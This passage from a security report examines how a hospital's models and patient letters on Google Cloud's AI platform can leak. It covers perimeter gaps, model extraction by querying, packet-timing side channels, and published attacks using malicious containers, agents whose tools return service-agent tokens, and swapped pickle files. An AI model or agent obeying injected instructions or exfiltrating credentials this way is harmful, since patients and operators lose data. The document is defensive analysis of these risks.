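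The list makes sense if it refers to stored files and to requests between projects. A perimeter can deny a request to copy the letters or the weight files to an outside project, but it cannot detect a sentence from a letter inside an answer. If a caller calculates a small model's weights from its answers, the result is a new file on the caller's machine, which was never a resource in the hospital's project.

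The list covers the results of batch predictions, which the platform writes to storage, but for online predictions it mentions only the requests. The entry for online requests presumably means that a program inside the perimeter cannot send patients' notes to a model in an outsider's project. The answer to an online request goes back to the caller, even if the caller is outside the perimeter. If the hospital has written an ingress rule for a partner clinic, every answer to the clinic leaves the perimeter with the hospital's permission.

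### Where the perimeter has gaps

A perimeter protects only the services on its list. Rizvi, a former Google Cloud engineer, reports in *The Truth about VPC Security Controls* that machines inside a perimeter had unrestricted access to a service he left off the list. He had assumed they could not reach it. If the hospital listed Agent Platform and Cloud Storage but forgot BigQuery, Google's database service for analysis, malicious code inside the perimeter could write the letters to a table in the attacker's project.

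Rizvi was unsure how best to block the services a customer does not use. The restricted address range and the list of accessible services can block them. Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter for a Virtual Private Cloud* describes firewall, private-connection and name-server settings as necessary for using a perimeter effectively.

A perimeter may not cover every way into a listed service. According to Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations*, it protects the administrative interface of AlloyDB, a database service, but not direct network connections to the databases. For NetApp Volumes, a file-storage service, it does not cover ordinary reads and writes over the network. If the hospital kept its letters in either service, someone with a network route and a valid login could read them without a perimeter check.

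Coverage can also change. Google Cloud withdrew perimeter support for one feature of its Gemini Cloud Assist tool on 13 April 2026 and later restored it. A hospital should therefore recheck the list periodically.

Services outside Google are a larger gap, because the perimeter does not stop the hospital's own machines from reaching them. Aviatrix's *The Gap Google’s Controls Do Not Close* gives the example of an AI agent that calls OpenAI's interface. Aviatrix sells network security, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but Google's own documentation confirms it. Google's Secure Web Proxy permits connections only to approved domain names. Aviatrix considers it a capable remedy but objects that customers must run it region by region and cannot use it on other clouds.

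Some models can fetch web pages while they work. Google Cloud disables this live fetching for projects in a perimeter, because malicious instructions could make a model leak a patient's name by putting it in the address it requests.

Service perimeters protect metadata less than data. Google Cloud defines data as the content of a resource, such as the text of a letter in a bucket, and metadata as its attributes, such as the bucket's name. It warns that people may sometimes copy or read metadata without a perimeter check, and recommends using IAM to limit access. The name "hiv-clinic-letters" reveals what a bucket holds, even to someone who hasn't opened it. File names are probably metadata too, so the hospital should not put patients' names in them.

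The order in which the hospital creates its endpoint and perimeter also matters. An endpoint created before the perimeter will not accept a new model, and if it is a shared public endpoint, Google Cloud says that prediction requests to it also fail. Similarly, an endpoint created inside a perimeter will not accept a new model after its project leaves. These failures are inconvenient, but someone will notice them.

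An agent deployed before the perimeter was created is more dangerous because it keeps working. Google Cloud warns that such an agent stays unprotected and can still reach the public internet. The hospital would have no obvious sign that the agent was exempt from the perimeter around the project. The hospital should list its agents before creating the perimeter, redeploy each one afterwards, and test whether the new copy can reach an outside address.

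Some of the quickest ways to create an endpoint do not work with a perimeter. These include one-click public deployment from Google's model catalogue and the automated setup for private endpoints, which was still in preview according to Google Cloud's instructions. An engineer under pressure might get around this by moving the model to a project outside the perimeter.

The hospital can also undo the protection with its own exceptions. To let staff use Google's web console, it might admit its offices' whole address range. A stolen key would then work from the hospital's guest wireless network if visitors shared that range. People who label data for the hospital also need an exception, and if they work at home, the access level gradually fills with home internet addresses.

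Perimeter bridges, which connect projects in different perimeters, are especially broad because they give the projects on each side equal access to the other. If the hospital builds one so that its research group can read anonymised records, programs in the clinical project can also write to the research project. Malware on the clinical side could leave identifiable letters where any researcher with permission might read them. IAM still applies, but the perimeter no longer separates the two projects. Ingress and egress rules can be much narrower, though not for every service. BigQuery's sharing feature, for example, does not support rules for individual methods, so an exception has to allow them all.

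### What the hospital can no longer see

Google Cloud states that request and response logging is unavailable with VPC Service Controls, so the hospital has to choose between the perimeter and Google's built-in logging of its model's responses.

That record would help investigators after an attack. In Google Cloud's version for Gemini and Claude models, each row can hold the full request, the full response, the time and the model used. Investigators could search the responses for patients' names and work out whom to notify. They could also check whether somebody had sent the same prompt a thousand times, or sent the opening lines of letters to see whether the model would continue them. Without a log, they may have to assume that everything the model memorised has leaked.

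Audit logs can still record who requested a prediction, when, and usually from which address. Google Cloud always logs model exports and deployments, but it records predictions in data-access logs, which are off until the customer enables them. A hospital with default settings would therefore have a log entry if an engineer exported the model once, but not if a program queried it a million times. The perimeter's log of denied requests would not show those queries either, because the perimeter allowed them.

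Peered private endpoints leave even fewer records. They do not support content logging even without a perimeter, and Google Cloud tells customers who want access logs to request them by email. Their response counter would show a sudden rise in traffic but not who caused it. If these endpoints do accept requests without a token, there may be no caller identity to record.

The hospital can get the missing record with a gateway, a program that forwards each request from the records application to the endpoint and returns the answer. The gateway can store the text of both, along with details the platform never receives, such as which doctor asked and which patient's file was open.

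An ordinary load balancer may not be enough, because load balancers usually log addresses, times and sizes, not the text of answers. Google Cloud says that customers can place one in front of some Agent Platform services to log and manage incoming traffic, through a Private Service Connect backend. But Google Cloud's *About accessing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform services through Private Service Connect endpoints* rules out such backends for online prediction. The instructions for dedicated private endpoints, however, describe a load balancer in front of the endpoint for customers who want their own encryption certificates. The hospital could write its own gateway or use Apigee, Google's product for managing interfaces, which can run inside a perimeter.

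The gateway is useful only if callers cannot bypass it. The hospital should grant the predict permission only to the gateway's service account and put only the gateway's project on the endpoint's list of permitted projects. If the endpoint is peered and does not check tokens, the hospital would also need firewall rules that let only the gateway connect.

A complete log of the answers is cheap to store, since 20,000 answers of 2 kilobytes a day add up to about 15 GB a year. The hospital could save space by recording a random 10% of them, which would still capture about 100,000 records from a million queries. But if somebody obtained a phone number in four queries, there would be a 66% chance that the log contained none of them. The full log is the better choice, stored in a separate project that few people can read.

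A perimeter can also keep logs from leaving. Some companies whose models Google resells require access to customers' prompts and answers to check for abuse. Google Cloud blocks this sharing by default for projects in a perimeter. Customers cannot allow it with an egress rule and must ask Google support instead. This protects the hospital, though it may rule out a model whose maker requires access to the logs.

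### Limiting a caller who is allowed in

Since the hospital cannot refuse the authorised caller, it has to limit what that caller can learn. The gateway can return less information in each answer, count queries and look for unusual ones.

Limiting the size of answers helps most when the model chooses from a short list. If it returns one of three diagnosis codes, each answer carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits. If it returns all three probabilities to four decimal places, an answer can carry about 26 bits. The gateway can remove the probabilities without affecting a doctor who needs only the code. A useful summary has to be longer, but the gateway can still cap its length and reject settings that doctors never use, such as a logit bias.

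A quota works if an attack needs many more answers than honest work does. If an attack takes $N$ answers and the caller may have $Q$ a day, it takes

$$T = \frac{N}{Q}$$

days. The answers to honest requests count too, because a dishonest caller can save them.

Suppose the hospital's small readmission model uses 30 measurements. A caller who sees its probabilities can calculate every weight from 31 answers, one more than the number of measurements. The partner clinic requests predictions for 20 patients a day, and the hospital sets the clinic's daily quota at 25. On the second day, the clinic has enough answers from its own patients alone, as long as their measurements vary enough. To prevent this with a quota, the hospital would have to limit the clinic to 30 answers over the model's whole life, which would make the model useless to the clinic.

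Hiding the probabilities protects this model better than any quota. Tramèr and colleagues needed roughly 2,050 queries for extraction when they saw only a yes or no, which would take 82 days at the clinic's quota. These queries would also fill the log with very similar and probably fictitious patients. The clinic can still easily make a rough copy by training its own model on the ordinary answers it collects.

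Suppose the clinic may request 500 summaries a day from the discharge-letter model, while the records application, which serves the whole hospital, may request 25,000. The application's quota for the readmission model is 250 a day. The table assumes 50,000 answers for a narrow imitation of the discharge-letter model and a million for a broader one, because nobody can say in advance how many examples a good copy needs. The last row uses the earlier estimate of 100 million queries for a model with a width of 4,096, and applies only if the endpoint returns probabilities and accepts a logit bias.

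| What the caller wants | Answers needed | Partner clinic | Records application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readmission model's weights | 31 | 2 days | 3 hours |
| A narrow imitation of the discharge-letter model | 50,000 | 100 days | 2 days |
| A broader imitation | 1 million | 5.5 years | 40 days |
| The discharge-letter model's last layer | 100 million | 548 years | 11 years |

For the language model, the quota lengthens an attack through a small caller from minutes to months or years. It does much less against an attacker who controls the records application, because they can save the 20,000 answers a day that the application's legitimate work already produces.

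The gateway needs a cap on total use across all callers as well as a cap on each caller. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, and a thief with logins from twenty clinics would collect answers twenty times as fast as a thief with logins from one. The caps should also count tokens, because a caller could otherwise get around a request limit by asking for longer answers.

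Quotas do not protect short secrets such as a phone number, which a caller may obtain in a few attempts. The hospital has to deal with this before deployment, through its choice of training data and training method.

The content log can help detect some misuse that stays within the quota. A genuine request for a summary concerns a patient whose file is open, so the gateway can compare each request with the hospital's appointment and admission records. Requests about fifty thousand invented patients would fail that comparison. The gateway should get those records directly from the hospital's systems, because an attacker who controls the records application could also lie about which files are open. The check does not catch a caller who makes genuine requests and saves the answers.

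### Timing and packet sizes

Someone without access to the model may also learn something by watching its encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size and timing of the packets, and a model that streams its answer sends a few tokens at a time. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or used packet size and timing from 28 language models to train classifiers to recognise the topic of a conversation. For many of the models, they could pick out 5 to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic without a false alarm. Padding the packets, sending tokens in batches and adding dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. IAM and the perimeter have no effect on this leak, but a private endpoint reduces the number of people who can watch the traffic. The hospital can go further by having the gateway hold each answer until it is complete and pad it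 to a standard length, though the doctor would have a short wait. A peered endpoint has no encryption, so the hospital would also have to prevent anyone from intercepting the traffic and reading the patient's notes.

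## Attacks that use the cloud platform's own service identities

The hospital can give every employee and application the narrowest possible permissions, keep its endpoint private, and still leave a path to its letters and models. The cloud platform does much of its work through its own service identities, which often have wider access than any engineer at the hospital, and code that runs on the platform's machines can use those identities.

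### Why the platform needs its own identities

A training job in a tenant project needs an identity with permission to read the discharge letters in the hospital's bucket. The platform uses a service agent rather than the engineer's own login, because the job may run for days after he logs off. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google creates a service agent at some point after a customer starts using a service that needs one. The customer may first notice it in the project's access policy or audit logs.

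Google cannot know in advance which bucket or table a customer will train on. If the service agent could read nothing until an administrator granted it access, many customers' first training jobs would fail. Broad default permissions avoid this. For example, Google Cloud says the main service agent needs no additional role to use an ordinary BigQuery table in its home project, but needs one for a table in another project.

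Code gets these permissions by querying the metadata service, an internal address available to programs on a cloud machine. The service returns a token for the identity the machine runs under, without requiring a password. Developers therefore don't have to store keys in their code, but the service cannot distinguish the hospital's training script from malicious code running on the same machine. In a confused deputy attack, someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them.

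Researchers have obtained tokens for three of the platform's service identities. Training jobs run by default as the Custom Code Service Agent. Containers that serve a customer's own model run under a different Google-managed account, `custom-online-prediction` (the serving account). AI agents on Google's hosting service run by default as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

### ModeLeak

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (November 2024) describes two flaws in Vertex AI. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products.

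The first attack required only permission to create custom training jobs. Whoever creates such a job chooses its container image, so the researchers built an image that opened a remote shell, which let them run commands on the machine from elsewhere. Their code ran in the tenant project as the Custom Code Service Agent. In the customer's own project, that identity could create, read, write and delete all storage buckets, access every BigQuery table and list every service account. At the hospital, a junior data scientist allowed to train models but not to open the letters could have read all of them by submitting a job.

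The machine's startup script also contained details of Google's internal image repositories. The researchers used these details to download images that their original account could not access. They could not determine how far this access extended, because Google sets permissions separately for each repository.

In the other attack, the victim deploys a model that the attacker has prepared. The researchers exported an ordinary model and found that one of its files specified the container image that would serve it. They changed the file to specify their own image, imported the model again and deployed it. When the serving machine started, it opened a shell for them under the serving account.

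The serving account had read-only permissions, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But the account could obtain login details for all three clusters (groups of machines that run containers) in the tenant project. The researchers listed the containers in these clusters and found the addresses of images behind other deployed models, including some that other teams had deployed. They downloaded these images with the account's token.

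They then found that the serving account could also copy the files of every deployed model, which the platform had placed in the tenant project's storage buckets. Some of these files were adapters, the small sets of additional weights produced by fine-tuning a language model. Google's console had disabled the export button for tuned language models, so owners could not use it to download their own adapters, but any other model deployed from the same project could have been used to copy them.

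Unit 42 warns that an attacker could use a stolen adapter to replicate the owner's tuning, but the attacker would need the base model it was made for. If the hospital had tuned an open model, the attacker could download it and run a working copy of the tuned version. If the hospital had tuned one of Google's closed models, the attacker could not run the adapter but could still examine it for traces of the training data.

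The researchers ran both attacks in their own test project. They reached all the models deployed from that project but did not report reading another customer's models. According to Unit 42, Google has since fixed both flaws. Unit 42 does not describe the changes.

### Agents that give away their credentials

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent on the same platform that had a malicious tool. Whenever someone sent the agent a request, the tool queried the metadata service and put the result in the answer, so the token for the Reasoning Engine Service Agent left through the agent's ordinary output. The Hacker News covered the research on 31 March in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026).

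With the token, the researchers could list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read everything in them. The storage permissions they reported did not allow them to write to the buckets. If the hospital kept its letters and weight files in the same project as a malicious agent, the attacker could read both, even if the agent was meant only to book appointments.

The token also let the researchers download Google's private container images that form the core of the agent service, and they found the names of other images they had not known about. In the tenant project they found the agent's build files, which referred to a restricted Google bucket, but the token did not let them open that bucket. An attacker who could alter Google's images might have infected other customers' agents. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from changing the production images.

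A token also has scopes, which limit the Google APIs it can be used with. By default, the agent's scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the customer could not edit them. A request also needs an IAM permission, which the agent lacked by default, so it could not read employees' mail unless somebody later granted that permission.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses, and recommended that customers replace the service agent with their own service account. Google has since changed the tool that deploys agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work, but Unit 42 reports no reduction in the service agent's default permissions.

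In January, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) had described another way to reach the same identity. The attacker is an employee with permission to update an existing agent. Shparaga and Hasson, who work for the security company XM Cyber, hid a remote shell in an agent's currency-conversion tool, and the shell opened when a request triggered the tool. The attacker needs no storage permissions, because the update can fetch its code from a public bucket in any account.

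The Reasoning Engine Service Agent could read the agent's stored conversations and memories as well as the buckets. Separating the letters from the agent would not protect those conversations and memories. If doctors had discussed patients with the agent, the conversations would contain their notes.

Shparaga and Hasson's other attack began with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant for read-only access. When a customer ran a cluster on the platform using Ray, a library that spreads a computing job over many machines, Google's web console showed viewers a link to an interactive shell on the cluster's main machine. Clicking it gave them root access, or full control of that machine. From there they could get a token for the Custom Code Service Agent.

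The service agent's role included permissions to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but the token's scopes blocked their use. The token could still be used to read from and write to storage buckets and BigQuery. A hospital employee with the Viewer role could therefore have altered the training data as well as copied it.

According to Shparaga and Hasson, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team, which would decide whether to change anything. Google's reply can reasonably be defended for the agent attack, because anyone allowed to change an agent's code controls what the agent does, and an administrator who grants that permission should expect it to include the agent's access. But an administrator is unlikely to expect a viewer of a Ray cluster to get full control of its main machine and write access to the project's data.

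### A model file replaced during upload

The attacks described so far required either some permission in the customer's project or a customer who deployed the attacker's model or agent. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack that began with neither. Hadad, a researcher at Unit 42, found the flaw it exploited in Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI, using a language model to help search the code.

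When an engineer uploads a model with the toolkit, the toolkit first copies the files to a staging bucket, and a service agent then reads them. If the engineer did not choose a bucket, the toolkit built a name from the project's ID and region, such as `hospital-models-vertex-staging-europe-west2`. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and anyone can claim an unused name. The toolkit checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it.

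An attacker who knew the hospital's project ID, which is often public, could create that bucket in his own project before the hospital did and set it to accept files from any logged-in Google Cloud user. The hospital's next upload would go to his bucket without a warning, and he would have a complete copy of the model before the hospital deployed it. The attack worked only if the hospital had not already created the default bucket in that region.

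He could also replace the model. Hadad set up a program that ran automatically whenever a file arrived in the bucket, and recorded these times in a test:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The toolkit uploads the victim's model file, 601 bytes long |
| 0.80 seconds | The attacker's program detects the file |
| 1.43 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
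| 2.46 seconds | Google's service agent reads the malicious file |

The attacker had about one second to spare. The test model was tiny, so the timing could differ for a large one.

The replacement was a pickle file, a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs while loading it, before the program can check what it has loaded. When the victim deployed the model, the instructions collected the serving account's token and sent it to the attacker.

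This was the same serving account as in ModeLeak, and Hadad could again use it to read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights. With the token, Hadad could also see the names of all BigQuery datasets and tables in the victim's project and who had access to the datasets, but does not report reading the tables' contents. Logs from the tenant project listed other active deployments.

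Hadad does not explain why the serving account could still read other models after Google's fixes to ModeLeak. The fixes may have been incomplete, or may have blocked only one particular way of reaching those models. Google Cloud warns against relying on the account for anything beyond reading its own model files, but does not promise that the account has no other permissions, so the warning does not show which explanation is right.

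Hadad reported the upload flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the top severity rating five days later. Version 1.144.0 of the toolkit, released on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket's name so an attacker could not predict the name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belongs to the caller's project. The toolkit runs on the customer's machines, so the hospital gets these protections only when it upgrades the toolkit. Hadad does not mention any change to what the serving account can read.

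### What a service perimeter would have stopped

None of the four studies reports a test inside a service perimeter. The following assessments are inferences from Google's description of its perimeters. They assume that the hospital restricted every supported service before creating its endpoints and agents.

| Attack | Would a perimeter stop the reading? | Would it stop the sending out? |
|---|---|---|
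| Malicious training job | Probably not | Yes for the internet and outside buckets, but not for a bucket inside |
| Malicious deployed model | Probably not | Yes for a remote shell, but not for answers |
| Agent that returns its token | Not if the agent reads the data itself | No for the token, but it should block use of the token from outside |
| Viewer with a shell on a Ray cluster | Probably not, if the perimeter admits the viewer | Yes for uploads to the internet, but not for what he sees on his screen |
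| Upload to the attacker's bucket | Does not apply, because the toolkit delivers the files | Yes for an upload from inside, but probably not from an outside laptop |

The perimeter offers weak protection against an attacker reading the hospital's data because the platform itself has to read that data. Denying the Custom Code Service Agent access to the letters would also make legitimate training fail. In the attack with a malicious deployed model, the stolen files were already in the tenant project where the malicious code was running, so the request did not obviously cross the hospital's boundary.

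A perimeter makes it harder to send data out because it removes the managed environment's default internet access, so the remote shells in ModeLeak would probably have failed to connect. But an insider does not need a remote shell. The junior data scientist could have his training job copy the letters into a bucket he is allowed to read in the same project. The perimeter would allow this because the data stays inside it, even though he would gain access to records that the hospital meant to keep from him.

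Blocking internet access is not enough. In the agent study, the agent returned its token in an answer, so anyone with permission to query it could receive the token without a separate outbound connection. A perimeter should block use of the token from an outsider's laptop, as it would with a stolen key. But the attacker could instead make the agent read the letters and return them in its answers. A malicious deployed model could similarly hide other models' weights in its answers, and an adapter is small enough to be extracted quickly this way.

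Whether the perimeter prevents theft in the upload attack depends on where the engineer uploads the model from. If she uses a machine inside the perimeter, the perimeter should deny the request because the attacker's bucket is outside, and the hospital loses nothing. If she uses a laptop outside, the upload does not cross the perimeter, and the attacker gets the model. When Google's service agent later tries to bring the replaced file into the hospital's project, the perimeter should deny that request, which would stop the attacker's code from running but would not recover the stolen copy.

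### The same risk on other clouds and inference servers

None of the four studies compares Google with its competitors, so they do not show that Google's platform is less secure than theirs. Other clouds also give credentials to the programs they run. On AWS, SageMaker uses an execution role that the customer chooses, and a container can normally obtain that role's credentials. On Azure, a prediction endpoint has a managed identity with its own permissions. If the role or identity can read every bucket or a whole storage account, malicious code in the container can too.

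On SageMaker, the customer chooses the role, so its access is easier to see than that of an account the provider manages. But an engineer in a hurry may choose a broad role so that everything works, which has the same effect as a broad default. SageMaker's network isolation avoids this problem because malicious code in an isolated container has no role to use.

An attacker does not always need a malicious model or permission to deploy one. Inference servers such as vLLM and Nvidia's Triton are complex programs that accept outside requests. If a flaw in one of them let a caller run code on the machine, the caller could query the metadata service just as a malicious model would. A private endpoint would reduce the number of people who could try this, but would not stop a compromised application that is allowed to call the model. The hospital therefore needs to patch its serving software and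 limit the permissions of the identity it runs under, even if it trusts every model it deploys.

### Narrower accounts

The most direct remedy is to replace the default identity with a service account that has only the permissions one program needs. The hospital could give its training job an account that can read the letters' bucket and write to one output bucket, and give its serving container an account that can read only the table of drug interactions. According to Google Cloud, such an account overrides the default access for that job or deployed model. Changing the service agents' permissions would not help with the serving container, which by default runs under a different account whose permissions customers cannot edit.

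A custom account protects only the jobs that use it. In ModeLeak's training attack, the attacker created the job himself, so he could have left out the custom account and been given the default one. The hospital therefore also has to restrict who may create training jobs. It could remove some of the service agent's permissions too, but would have to test whether the platform's other features still worked.

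Batch prediction jobs also still use the platform's service agent to access Cloud Storage and BigQuery, even when the hospital has configured a custom account. Fetching images from the registry relies on a default account too. To use a custom account for serving, the hospital must make the platform's main service agent an administrator of that account, so someone who took over the agent could take over the custom account as well. Each service allows at most 20 custom accounts per project in a region, a limit that a large organisation with a separate account for each model could exceed.

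Google now offers a separate identity for each AI agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes tokens that are tied to a certificate and work only in the agent's intended environment. If Unit 42's researchers had received such a token in an answer and tried it on their own machine, they would have got an error. The listed default permissions are also narrower. They cover access to models and to the agent's own logs, conversations and memories, but not to the project's storage.

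The hospital must request an agent identity when it creates the agent. Otherwise the agent runs under a service agent or an ordinary service account. The console shows which identity each agent has, so the hospital can find any that still use the default. It can also set a principal access boundary, which limits the resources an agent may reach even if somebody later grants it too much access.

The certificate does not stop malicious code from using the token inside the agent's own environment. If the hospital has allowed the agent to read the letters, the code can read them too and return them in the agent's answers. Whoever creates the agent can also disable the certificate requirement with a setting. Google Cloud strongly discourages this, but a malicious employee who deploys an agent has a motive to do it.

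Shparaga and Hasson recommend that customers review who has the ready-made Viewer role, limit access to Ray clusters to people who need the computing power, and tightly restrict who can update agents. The hospital could write a custom role that lets an auditor see models and endpoints without the two permissions that opened the Ray shell. Permission to deploy a model or update an agent is effectively permission to run code, and the hospital should treat it that way.

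### Separate projects

In both ModeLeak and the upload study, the serving account read models that shared a tenant project with the malicious one. According to Unit 42, each tenant project is dedicated to one customer project. If the hospital gave each sensitive model its own project, a malicious model deployed in another project should not share a tenant project with any of them. Unit 42 recommends at least separating development and testing from production. A data scientist could then try a model from a public site in a project that contains no patient data.

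The letters should have their own project too. By default, the service agent in the model project needs an extra role to read a bucket in another project. The hospital could let the training account read the letters while the model trains, then remove the permission. An attacker who submitted a training job a month later could not read the letters, although the model's weights might still contain parts of them.

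Separate projects take more work to administer. Each needs its own permissions, network connections and logs, and engineers may ask for broad access to all the projects to save time. If all the projects are inside one perimeter, only IAM separates them, so one service account with access to every project would undo the separation.

### Safe files and checks on ownership

The hospital can store weights in a format such as safetensors instead of pickle. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a description of their shape, and loading it does not run code from the file. If Hadad's victim had used a serving program that accepted only this format, the malicious pickle file would have failed to load.

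This would not have stopped ModeLeak's malicious model, because the attacker changed the container image, not the weights. Many ordinary machine-learning models are also awkward to store without pickle, since they consist of Python objects as well as arrays. Unit 42 found that Google's agent service packaged agents' code as pickle files. The hospital therefore has to check the container and serving code as carefully as the weights, and should build the image itself from software it has reviewed.

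For uploads, the hospital should use version 1.148.0 of the toolkit or later and name a staging bucket that it owns. It can also calculate a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the file that reaches the registry. Comparing the hashes would detect the replacement in Hadad's test before deployment. But the attacker would already have a copy of the model, so only the ownership check or a perimeter that denies the upload can prevent the theft.

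Blocking outbound connections is still worthwhile because it stops the quickest ways of sending out a stolen file or token. It helps less when the malicious code can read more data, since the code can still put that data into its answers. A compromised container that can reach only its own weights and a table of drug interactions can leak little else this way, while one using a service agent that has broad permissions can search every letter and send the most damaging ones first.
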